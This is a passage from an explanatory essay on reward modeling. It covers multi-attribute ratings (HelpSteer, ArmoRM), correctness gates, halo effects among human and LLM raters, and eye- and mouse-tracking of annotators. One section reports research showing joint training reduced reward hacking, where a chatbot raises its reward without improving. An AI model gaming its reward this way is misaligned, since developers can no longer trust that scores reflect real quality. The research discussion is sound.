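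About 200 annotators scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four attributes. Correctness means including all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means clear and consistent expression. Complexity is how much expertise someone would need to write the response, and verbosity is how much detail it contains. The annotators scored each response on its own instead of comparing it with others.

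*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with about 1,000 annotators. The table shows how closely each attribute tracked helpfulness in the two datasets, and how well pairs of raters agreed in *HelpSteer2* (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
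|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In the first dataset, the four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three added almost nothing to the prediction. These raters seem to have cared about correctness far more than the third view would suggest, although the table shows only how correct they thought the responses were.

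The agreement figures for HelpSteer2 also partly reflect filtering. In the first round, agreement on correctness was only 0.47. NVIDIA and its contractor then clarified the guidelines, added two raters when the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness, kept the three who agreed most, and removed people who often disagreed with others. The final dataset leaves out about half of all annotations. Many of these were probably careless, but if four laypeople and a doctor had scored the polished paracetamol answer, this procedure would probably have dropped the doctor. Even with separate scores, the developer still has to decide whose correctness score should count.

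The HelpSteer2 reward model has five outputs, one for each attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and the raters' scores. This makes it a multi-objective reward model. The researchers then combined three of the outputs:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Anyone can read these weights, but the researchers chose them because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, not through a debate about what chatbots should value. RewardBench is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The weights are also less informative than they look, because the formula gives most of its weight to helpfulness and correctness, which are nearly the same variable in this dataset.

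A large weight on correctness didn't guarantee a more truthful chatbot either. When the researchers used this score for reinforcement learning, the chatbot's result on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test.

### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

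HelpSteer2's formula uses the same weights for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, consider this too rigid, because safety matters far more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it poses a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, sets the weights separately for each prompt.

To build ArmoRM, the researchers started with an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters and froze it. The model represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers. They fitted a linear regression from these numbers to 19 attribute scores from eight datasets, after converting every score to a scale from 0 to 1. The attributes include the five from HelpSteer, truthfulness, honesty, safety, and several aspects of computer code. No response had all 19 scores, so they left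 the missing ones out of the regression. People supplied the HelpSteer scores, but GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback, the largest of the datasets.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any positive combination of them would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted each score:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute's score is adjusted by subtracting λ times the verbosity score, with a separate λ for each attribute chosen so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. This can penalize long answers too much when they really are better. Suppose that correctness and verbosity have equal variance and a Pearson correlation of 0.5, which makes λ 0.5. A long answer with 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for verbosity then gets 0.35, while a short answer with 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.55, even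 though it is less correct. The correction also depends on its reference data, and training can change how length relates to quality.

A small neural network called the gating network then reads the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight, g. The weights can't be negative and they add up to 1. The final score is

R = g₁ × adjusted score₁ + g₂ × adjusted score₂ + … + g₁₉ × adjusted score₁₉

To train the gating network, the researchers kept everything else fixed and returned to preference pairs, using about a million from ten datasets. They minimised the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with one extra learned factor that scales the score differences.

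ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and the HelpSteer2 reward model, which had more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. ArmoRM's advantage over the Bradley–Terry model was largest on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). The researchers didn't test ArmoRM with fixed weights, so the gains could come from the attribute data, the gating network or the extra preference pairs.

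The gating network brings back the problem that supporters of separate scoring wanted to avoid, because it learns its weights from pooled preferences. In the earlier example where only one rater in five checked accuracy, polish was worth 1.00 and accuracy 0.40. If these were the only attributes, a gating network trained on pairs that differed in one of them at a time would give polish 71% of the weight and accuracy 29%, even if the attribute scores were perfect. A developer could inspect and overrule these weights, which is harder with a single score. But the learned weights would still reflect what the pool of raters rewarded, and they would be the same for everyone who asked the same question.

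### Whether the weights explain the score

The weights alone may not reveal what decided a particular comparison. Suppose the gating network gives safety a weight of 0.6 and correctness a weight of 0.4 for the paracetamol question. Both answers score 0.9 for safety, and their correctness scores are 1.0 and 0.6. Safety has the larger weight but contributes nothing to the difference between the answers, while correctness contributes 0.16, its weight of 0.4 times the score gap of 0.4.

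*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that have no named attributes. Its reward model has 20 scoring components, or "experts", and a router that weights them according to the prompt. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each expert does, usually by reading the prompts on which it had the most weight. This shows which prompts an expert receives, but not how it judges the responses. The paper proposes instead reading the pairs where the expert contributed most, measured as its weight times the difference between its scores for the two responses.

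On a dataset of Reddit preferences, an expert favoured the same response as the whole model in 78% of the examples chosen by weight and 93% of those chosen by contribution. Contributions therefore describe an expert's role better than weights do, although some of this improvement is automatic, since a large contribution pulls the total in the same direction. With either method, removing the expert reversed the model's choice in only about 8% of cases, so even in the examples where an expert matters most, the other experts usually produce the same choice without it.

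### Training attribute scores and preferences together

Separate scoring is expensive, because each response needs several judgements and good ones are hard to collect. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one network on attribute scores and ordinary preference pairs at the same time. The network uses a shared internal representation of each response to produce a single preference score, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and several attribute scores, trained to match the ratings. The two kinds of data don't have to cover the same prompts.

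The paper's first theorem links the two kinds of output. Once training has converged, there are constants c and ε such that, for every response,

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

The proof assumes that the internal representation is bounded and varies in every direction, and that responses that win comparisons also tend to have higher attribute scores. If c is positive, a high preference score then sets a minimum for the average attribute score. The researchers use this to explain why, in their experiments, the preference score alone worked about as well as the preference and attribute scores combined.

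This guarantee matters only if ε is small. When the representation is bounded, both scores are bounded too, so a large enough ε will always satisfy the inequality. The guarantee also concerns the average, and a response that scores 1 on four attributes and 0 on correctness still averages 0.8. According to a second theorem, under the same assumptions and with enough data, joint training gives both kinds of score a lower mean squared error than training either one alone.

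In the experiments, joint training with a seven-billion-parameter model, 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the attribute scores' accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0 to 79.9. With a smaller model, it raised the preference score's accuracy from 64.2 to 71.0. An eight-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's result with 20,000 attribute-rated examples, while ArmoRM had used about 585,000.

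Joint training also reduced reward hacking, in which a chatbot raises its reward without becoming better. When the researchers trained chatbots against an ordinary reward model, quality rose at first and then fell, but with the joint model it kept rising. However, they measured quality with a "gold" reward model that had learned from a large collection of preference pairs, so other developers could have built it by pooling. RewardBench also tests overall choices between responses. These results therefore show that attribute ratings help to predict pooled preferences, but not that the correctness score became a better measure of correctness. That score could even have become worse if the preference pairs taught the shared network to associate polish with quality.

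### Weighted sums and correctness gates

All these methods end in a weighted sum, which lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. In the paracetamol case, suppose a rater gives the polished answer 0.6 for correctness, because its warnings are right and only the daily limit is wrong. The developer weights correctness at 0.6 and polish at 0.4. The last column shows the result of using a correctness gate instead, which gives zero to any answer scoring below 0.9 for correctness and applies the weighted sum to the rest.

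| Answer | Correctness | Polish | Weighted sum | With correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, eight tablets | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Polished, twelve tablets | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0 |

The polished answer wins under the weighted sum but loses under the gate. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 would let the plain answer win this comparison, 0.76 to 0.72. But if the rater had given the polished answer 0.7 for correctness, the polished answer would still win, 0.79 to 0.76. Any weight on polish can outweigh a small enough deduction for an error, and raters may deduct only a little for a dangerous mistake.

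A gate relies heavily on the correctness score. If a layperson believes the wrong limit is right and scores the polished answer 1.0 for correctness, that answer passes the gate and wins by 1.00 to 0.68. If a rater mistakenly scores the plain answer 0.6 for correctness, that answer loses 0.24 points under the weighted sum but scores zero under the gate. A gate also gives a chatbot no guidance when all its attempts fail the gate, because they all score zero.

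In this example, "correctness" mixes the crucial fact with several minor ones, which is part of the problem. Rubric-based rewards, which became more common in 2025 and 2026, address this by listing in advance what a judge should check. A rubric for this question could have separate items for the maximum of eight tablets, the gap between doses and the warning about alcohol. A developer could then make only the first item a gate. Someone still has to write the rubric, and a person who doesn't know that the daily limit matters may leave it out. In the 2026 work on query-specific rubrics for research reports, the rubrics are learned from human preferences, so the choice of attributes can also depend on what raters noticed.

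Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, compared several ways of combining objectives on competition mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. They wanted a language model to prioritize correctness, then good reasoning, then conciseness. A language-model judge scored the reasoning on four fixed criteria: correctness, verification, clarity and efficiency.

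Their own method ranks the objectives in strict order of priority. They first trained specialist models, each good at one or more objectives. The main model then attempted a problem, and the method checked the attempt against the objectives in order. The main model learned from the specialist for the first objective it failed, so if an answer was wrong, it learned from the correctness specialist regardless of the answer's length. The method also removed any part of a specialist's correction that conflicted with a specialist for a higher-priority objective.

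The table shows the results with two specialists. The last column gives each model's gain in conciseness as a percentage of the conciseness specialist's gain. The accuracy figure for the correctness gate is calculated from the share of the specialist's gain that the paper reports.

| Method | Accuracy | Conciseness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 55.9% | 356% |
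| Weighted sum, correctness weighted 25 times as much | 70.0% | 91% |
| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 49% |
| Strict order | 74.5% | 47% |

With equal weights, the model learned to write much shorter answers (6,200 tokens on average, down from 16,300) and got many more problems wrong. Even when correctness had 25 times the weight, the trained model was no more accurate than the starting model. The gate prevented this by giving credit for conciseness and good reasoning only when the answer was correct.

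The evidence that a strict order works better than a gate is weaker. The difference in accuracy is about one point, with a margin of roughly half a point on each figure, so it could be chance. The strict-order method also learned from specialists and the gate didn't, so they differ in more than how they combine objectives. A version that assigned specialists at random is a better comparison. It kept 30% of the available gain in accuracy, compared with 95% when the strict order determined the assignments. Neither figure includes the step that removes conflicts.

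With four specialists and five objectives, the strict-order method kept 91% of the accuracy gain, compared with 57% for the gate. But it ended slightly below the starting model on verification and efficiency, which came third and fourth in the order. Jang and colleagues accept this as a consequence of strict priorities, since later objectives may rarely be considered. A public chatbot could have the same problem if its developer ranked tone below several other attributes. Mathematics also suits gates, because the correctness check doesn't depend on a rater who might prefer a confident answer.

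### Can raters keep attributes apart?

Outside mathematics, separate scoring usually depends on people who can judge correctness without being influenced by polish. Psychologists have doubted for over a century that people can do this. The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to affect judgements of particular qualities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives figures from Edward Thorndike, who first described the effect. One judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with the ratings for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. The textbook attributes such high correlations between unrelated abilities to judges who rate people they like highly on everything.

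Later psychologists broadened the term. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a 1981 definition that also covers direct links between two attributes, with no overall impression involved. The paracetamol case fits this definition, since polish may directly raise the score for correctness.

A correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really occur together. To test for one, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked him more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent,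 but the great majority of the second group disliked it.

The lecturer might have smiled more in the warm interview, so the researchers showed both films without sound to another 34 students. This group gave his appearance and mannerisms nearly the same ratings in both versions. What he said had therefore changed how people judged his looks, even though they could see him for themselves. Most students denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings.

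Hosking and colleagues found something similar with chatbot responses, where raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers. In the HelpSteer2 data, raters who misjudged a response's correctness probably tended to misjudge its helpfulness in the same direction. The two scores had a correlation of 0.94, which is higher than the reliability of the ratings should allow if the errors in each score were unrelated. Agreement between two raters was about 0.79 for each attribute, which gives the mean of three raters a reliability of 0.92 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so the correlation should have been at most 0.92.

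This calculation is rough, because the margin is small and the agreement statistic only approximates reliability. The shared errors may also have a cause other than a halo effect. Helpfulness ought to depend on correctness, so a rater who missed the wrong dose would reasonably score the answer too highly on both. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06, but this is weak evidence against a halo effect. More detail isn't always better, so a good impression gives a rater no obvious reason to change the verbosity score.

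Language models that act as judges can also mix attributes. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared how GPT-4 and human raters scored the coherence and consistency of summaries. The correlation between the two scores was 0.979 for GPT-4 and 0.315 for the human raters, who distinguished the attributes much better. GPT-4 gave all its scores in a single output, so it could base later ones on earlier ones.

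More recent models may show no more halo than people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in essay marking by estimating each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then checking whether a judge's remaining errors on different criteria were correlated. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the language models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human markers. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. None of the models showed more halo than the human marker with the higher correlation.

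These figures depend heavily on the method. When Sunkavalli analysed the human markers without the language models, the markers' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 instead of 0.36 to 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same project had suggested that the models were worse than people, but it used different essays for each group. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. A single halo figure is not enough to conclude that one group of raters keeps attributes apart better than another.

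Asking about each attribute separately seems to help language models. When Sunkavalli had six models score each criterion in a separate request, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six models. HelpSteer's annotators scored all five attributes of a response together, so its data can't show whether the same change would help people. A developer could test this by giving each attribute to a different group of raters. The raters who scored correctness would still see the polish, though, unless the developer first converted the answers to plain text.

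Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to different kinds of training before they rated videos of people's job performance. Training them to avoid rating errors such as halo reduced halo but didn't make their ratings more accurate. Training aimed at accuracy made ratings more accurate, but combining the two programmes gave less accurate ratings than accuracy training alone. In the paracetamol case, laypeople warned about polish might give the polished answer a lower score for correctness, but they might lower the plain answer's score too, because they still wouldn't know that the limit is eight tablets.

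## Do raters look at different parts of a response?

In the paracetamol example, training can't help a rater who never reads the sentence that gives the daily limit. We can't tell from the layperson's vote whether they read it, but we might be able to tell from a recording of where they looked.

### What eye and mouse recordings measure

An eye-tracker estimates where on a screen a person is looking, between 60 and 1,000 times a second in the studies below. Readers' eyes pause on a word, usually for a fraction of a second, and then jump. Researchers call the pauses fixations and the jumps saccades, and readers take in text only during fixations. Software assigns each fixation to a word or region. Dwell time is the total length of all fixations on that word or region. Re-reading appears as backward jumps, or as a return to a passage the reader had left.

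An eye-tracker can show fairly reliably that someone read a paragraph about dosage, but less reliably that they read the word "twelve" in it. Readers take in around 21 characters at a time, so they often read short words without looking directly at them. The recorded position also tends to drift up or down, which can place a fixation on the wrong line.

Eye-trackers also require people to come to a laboratory. To reach more raters, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text on the screen and had raters uncover it with the mouse as they read. The time the pointer spends on a word is used in place of dwell time. The researchers ignored visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the pointer was probably just passing, and longer than four seconds, when the rater had probably stopped reading. Earlier experiments found that this method captures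 skipping and going back much as an eye-tracker does. But it slows people down, and some participants complained about that.

Researchers who use any of these recordings rely on the eye-mind assumption, that people look at whatever they are thinking about and look longer when it takes more effort. But people can fixate on something and still not notice it because their attention is elsewhere, according to a review, *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*. And de Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, point out that eye movements don't reflect memory retrieval. When the doctor reads "twelve tablets" and remembers that the limit is eight, the recording may not show the step that decides the vote.

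De Langis and Kang's experiment shows how much the words readers look at can differ from the words people call important. Twenty people read 90 short texts, such as tweets and film reviews, in blocks. Each block was supposed to be all polite, all impolite, all positive or all negative, but occasionally a text broke the pattern, and the researchers looked for words that held readers' gaze. Other people had already highlighted the words they thought gave each text its style. In "Thank you for your kind comment", they highlighted "thank you", while readers' eyes rested on "your kind comment".

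The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of passages that both the highlights and the gaze data marked by the number that either marked. The result was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the gaze measure. They call this a partial overlap, but two unrelated methods that each marked half the text would overlap by 0.33 on average. The strength of the highlighting was also almost uncorrelated with the strength of the gaze. Because the highlights and the gaze came from different people, the gap may partly reflect differences between individuals. Even so, it would be unsafe to infer a rater's weights from where they looked.

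### How people read responses before judging them

Four datasets record people reading chatbot responses and judging them. One is PreferRead, the mouse-tracking data from de Langis and colleagues. The others are OASST-ETC (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, *OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025), GREAT (He, Liu and colleagues, *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, 2026), and IFLLM (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026).

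| Dataset | Participants | Task | Recording | Compares raters with one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST-ETC | 24 people with at least a master's degree | Judge 30 pairs each | Eye-tracker | No, only preferred with rejected responses |
| GREAT | 38 students | Judge 15 pairs of short texts each | Eye-tracker | No, only better-rated with worse-rated texts |
| PreferRead | 300 online raters | Judge 10 pairs each, with three raters per pair | Mouse over blurred text | Yes |
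| IFLLM | 59 online workers | Ask 1,336 questions and judge the answers | Webcam and mouse | Only their general reading styles |

In OASST-ETC, participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, and fixated on their words slightly more often. The differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation. The preference labels came from the original dataset and had been given by other people, so the result doesn't link a reader's gaze to that reader's own choice. When several people had read the same response, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues averaged their recordings to reduce individual differences. This is reasonable for studying responses, but it removes the information needed to study raters.

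The wording of the responses explains part of the result. The researchers ran the same comparison on synthetic gaze, which a model predicts from the text alone. The predicted reading times were also longer for rejected responses, though by less. When the researchers kept only the pairs with unanimous judgements, the difference remained in the recorded gaze but was no longer statistically clear in the synthetic gaze. So judging may have a real but small effect.

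GREAT used texts from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preference labels. About 17 people read each text on average, enough to compare readers well, but He et al. instead tested how well gaze predicted the original MT-Bench scores. Three gaze measures (total fixation time, dwell time per pixel and the number of backward jumps) together explained 9.9% of the variation in scores. Adding a measure of how predictable the text was to a language model raised this to 11.9%.

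The direction of the effects is confusing. Better texts had shorter total fixation times but longer dwell times per pixel. He and colleagues predicted shorter dwell times for better texts and found the opposite, but they describe the prediction as supported. The result also seems to conflict with OASST-ETC, where rejected responses took more time per word.

I would expect no fixed relationship, because people look longer at a passage for different reasons.

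Raters can look longer at a sentence because they find it confusing, interesting or suspicious. A doctor who stops to check the dose would spend longer on the wrong answer and then reject it, while a layperson might spend longer on the same answer because they like it.

PreferRead allows a more direct look at raters, because three people rated each of its 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Raters spent a measurable time on only about 55% of the words in the responses. Some skipping is expected, since readers don't need to dwell on words like "a" and "the", but the skipped words were concentrated towards the end. Raters also skipped more words in the response they rejected (about 22) than in the one they chose (about 16). De Langis and colleagues conclude that raters often decide partway through. If the polished paracetamol answer gave its daily limit in the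 last paragraph, the limit would be in the part that raters are most likely to miss.

In 54% of trials, raters went back to something they had already read. They returned to the response they later chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. They seem to have been confirming a choice more often than looking for reasons against it.

The researchers then compared raters who agreed about a pair with raters who disagreed. For each two raters, they measured the overlap between the words each had focused on, again dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.16 for raters who agreed and 0.13 for raters who disagreed. If both raters focused on the same number of words, they shared about 28% of those words when they agreed and 23% when they disagreed. The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

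Both overlaps look low, but the right baseline is unclear. Two raters who each picked a quarter of the words at random would overlap by 0.14, and two who each picked half would overlap by 0.33. The study also has no recordings of one rater reading the same pair twice, so it can't separate lasting differences in what people look at from ordinary variation in how one person reads. Saravanan and colleagues identified the same problem for preference labels.

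If raters disagreed mainly because they read different passages, the gap between 0.16 and 0.13 should probably be larger. Raters who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, and they read about 7% more slowly, which suggests hesitation. This fits the noise view slightly better than the voting view, because people with firm but opposite preferences would have little reason to hesitate. However, two raters can read the same words and still judge different features. A map of focused words would miss a disagreement about tone or layout, because neither is in any one sentence.

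Chang and colleagues recorded workers in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. Workers chose topics, asked at least three questions about each and judged the answers, while the researchers used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. The researchers then grouped the recordings by reading pattern. Some workers read steadily to the end, some read part of the answer and then went back to earlier text, and some hardly read at all. These differences are large, but the workers asked their own questions, so they saw different answers. A worker who barely read an answer may have been careless, or the answer may have been obviously useless.

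People also read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one and concentrated on different parts of the two responses. Pointer movements matched gaze closely only for longer responses, which people had to scroll. For short responses, pointer movements and gaze were weakly related, so pointer movements on an ordinary page are a poorer substitute for gaze than pointer movements over blurred text.

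### Looking at the option about to win

The clearest link between where a person looks and what they choose comes from a study of images. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, showed 30 people a written prompt and two AI-generated images side by side. Each person judged 60 pairs, for a total of 1,800 trials. For most of a trial, people looked at the two images about equally. In the last second before they pressed a key, their gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose, and by the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade.

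Where people looked last was enough to predict their choice 76% of the time, but this is of limited interest because they had nearly decided by then. Without the last fixation, the other gaze measures still predicted 68% of choices. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other image for 2.13 seconds.

People also switched their gaze between the images more often when they were less confident, at 0.38 times a second with low confidence and 0.31 with high confidence. Guesses about confidence based on the number of switches were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common kind of choice. This switching resembles the back-and-forth reading of raters who disagreed in PreferRead. A developer could perhaps use it to find labels that don't express a settled preference.

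These results may not carry over to text. People can take in an image at a glance but must read a response in order, and the people in OASST-ETC and GREAT saw the two texts one after the other. The study also treated each image as a single region, so it doesn't show whether one person looked at the faces and another at the background. At least ten people judged every pair, but the researchers didn't compare one person's gaze with another's. The cascade also doesn't show whether people look more at an option because they prefer it, and Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that looking at an option can itself increase people's preference for it.

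### When people ignore an attribute altogether

Economists have studied a more extreme difference between people, in which some ignore an attribute completely. They call this attribute non-attendance. It matters in discrete choice experiments, where people choose repeatedly between options with listed attributes, such as medicines with different prices and side effects. Researchers estimate a weight for each attribute from the choices, much as in policy capturing. The standard calculation assumes that everyone considered every attribute.

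Suppose everyone who reads the whole list gives milder side effects a weight of 0.8 and each extra pound of cost a weight of −0.4. Milder side effects are then worth 0.8/0.4, or £2. If a quarter of people never look at the price, the average weight on a pound shrinks to about −0.3, and the estimate rises to 0.8/0.3, or £2.67, which is more than anyone in the example would pay after reading the price. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model's trade-off between accuracy and polish, as in the earlier case where one rater in five checked the facts.

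*Gender, caste, and heterogeneous farmer preferences for wheat varietal traits* reports that only about 28% of the Indian farmers in a choice experiment took every attribute into account. Nearly half ignored whether the wheat tended to fall over, while only about 5% ignored its yield. Another 5% or so ignored everything except cost, and excluding this small group from the analysis markedly changed the estimated value of every trait.

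Researchers usually find out what people ignored by asking them or by inferring it from their choices. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* uses both methods and describes the literature as inconclusive about which is better.

The usual method of inference is a latent class model, which *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* applies to livestock markets. The model assumes that people belong to a few hidden groups. One group might consider both price and side effects, a second only price and a third only side effects, with a weight of zero on whatever the group ignores. The calculation then finds the group sizes and weights that make the observed choices most probable:

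P(choice) = share₁ × P(choice in group 1) + share₂ × P(choice in group 2) + …

Nobody observes who belongs to which group, so the model can give only a probability for each person.

This method can misclassify people who consider an attribute but care little about it. If everyone in the "considers price" group must have a weight of −0.4, someone with a weight of −0.05 fits better in the group whose weight is zero. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, warn that the usual models therefore overestimate how many people ignore attributes. A reward model with the same constraint could mistake a rater who reads the dose but cares little about it for one who doesn't read it.

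Eye-tracking can test whether raters look at different parts of a response. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, had 32 people choose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither, for either joint pain or sleep problems. Each person made eight choices, with three to eight attributes shown. They counted an attribute as ignored if the person never fixated on it for either medicine.

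With three attributes, all 32 people looked at every attribute in the joint-pain choice, and 28 did in the sleep choice. With eight attributes, only about half did. On average, just over 16% of people missed the price, and up to 31% missed a warning on the label. People who looked at an attribute for one medicine didn't always compare it across medicines. In one choice, 44% of people never looked at the price of the conventional medicine.

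Most participants said afterwards that all the attributes were potentially relevant to them. So at least some of them missed information they would have wanted to consider, which supports the view that pooled ratings undervalue what is hard to notice. The participants were mostly well-educated university staff who knew a machine was tracking their eyes, so online raters may well miss more. Higher stakes seem to help, since the review of eye movements cites a finding that people use up to 20% more of the information when their choices have real consequences.

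People ignored different attributes in different choices. Only ten of the 32 people attended to a constant share of the attributes across all eight choices. Similarly, raters who check doses only in short answers would give accuracy a different weight depending on the answer's length.

A chatbot's response is also harder to study than a medicine label. The price on a label has its own box, so a researcher can see whether someone looked at it, but accuracy isn't in any one place in a response. A rater may look straight at "twelve tablets" and notice the number without considering whether it's true.

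### Adding gaze to reward models

Several groups have tried to improve reward models by giving them information about how people read, as well as the text. Some use recorded gaze from people who read the responses. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic gaze in a method called GazeReward. The table shows how often each reward model picked the response that people preferred.

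| Added information | Test data | Text only | With added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | GREAT, strong preferences | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| Recorded gaze | IFLLM | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| Recorded mouse movements | IFLLM | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Recorded gaze and mouse movements | IFLLM | 55.5% | 64.2% |
| Synthetic gaze | OASST1 | 65.5–66.3% | 70.2–71.5% |
| Synthetic gaze | HelpSteer2 | 53.3–54.7% | 58.7–62.4% |

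For GREAT, He and colleagues trained a small network on a frozen language model's representation of each text, with and without the gaze measures. They tested only on strong preferences, which made up about 30% of the data, or roughly 146 pairs. The 3.8-point gain therefore amounts to five or six more correct predictions.

The gain in IFLLM is larger, but the comparison overstates it. Chang and colleagues used a different kind of model, a random forest, for the recordings than for the text. When they gave the recordings to the text model as well, it reached only 59.0%. They also chose the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the test data. A random forest with every measure scored 60.7%.

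Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the preferences that their reward models predicted. A language-model judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that used mouse movements but not gaze improved it by 0.35. Predictions that used both improved it by only 0.19, perhaps because webcam gaze data is so noisy. Mouse movements may be more useful in practice. Websites can already record them, which the researchers acknowledge is a privacy risk.

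Recorded signals are hard to use during reinforcement learning, because a chatbot generates huge numbers of new responses and someone would have to read each one before the reward model could use their gaze. Synthetic gaze avoids this problem. In GazeReward, a separate model uses the prompt and response to predict measures such as how long a reader would look at each word or part of a word. A small network converts these predictions into the same form as the reward model's representation of the text. The reward model receives both and is trained on preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

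The table shows the best version of GazeReward for each of three base models. On RewardBench, these versions scored 58% to 61%, while the same models without gaze scored 41% to 51%, no better than guessing. The gains are consistent, but these were weak reward models to begin with, trained on about 6,000 examples.

The gains may also have little to do with gaze. The predictions are made from the text alone, so they can't add any information about a reader that isn't already in the text. They may help because they direct the reward model to long, rare or surprising words, or because the extra network gives it more capacity. A useful control would be to shuffle the predicted reading times among the words and measure how much of the gain remained.

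Synthetic gaze can't show differences between raters, because the model predicts one reading pattern for each response, the same for the doctor and the layperson. Recorded gaze could in principle distinguish them, but GREAT and IFLLM both used it to predict a choice, not to identify the feature that caused it. If a layperson reads the polished answer to the end and picks it, a more accurate reward model will be better at predicting that mistake.

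### Experts and laypeople

None of these studies shows experts and laypeople reading the same response differently, but most of the designs would have hidden such a difference. The study by He and colleagues left out mathematics and code and used texts that didn't require specialist knowledge. Participants in OASST-ETC could skip prompts they didn't feel qualified to judge. Chang and colleagues offered topics that people had probably heard of but didn't know well. De Langis and colleagues recruited from the general public, though they suggest law and medicine as areas for future work.

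*LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. Thirteen people searched for victims in a computer game, sometimes with advice from a language model. "Experts" kept checking the advice against the map, while "novices" relied on it more passively. But the researchers assigned these groups by scores on tests of attention and visual search, not by knowledge of rescue work. The players were also following advice, not judging its quality.

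A direct test would have doctors and laypeople read the same paracetamol answers and then ask them what daily limit each answer gave. Laypeople who never looked at the limit would be unable to report it. Those who could repeat "twelve" would either not have known it was wrong or have cared more about something else. The doctors might not look at the number any longer than the laypeople, since someone who knows the limit can recognise a wrong one at a glance.

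## Do raters' stated reasons match what moves their ratings?

A rater who can repeat the daily limit has noticed it, but may not have based their vote on it. A developer could ask for a rationale, the rater's own account of why they preferred an answer. The layperson might sincerely say that the polished answer was "more accurate and informative" without mentioning the confident tone that made it seem accurate.

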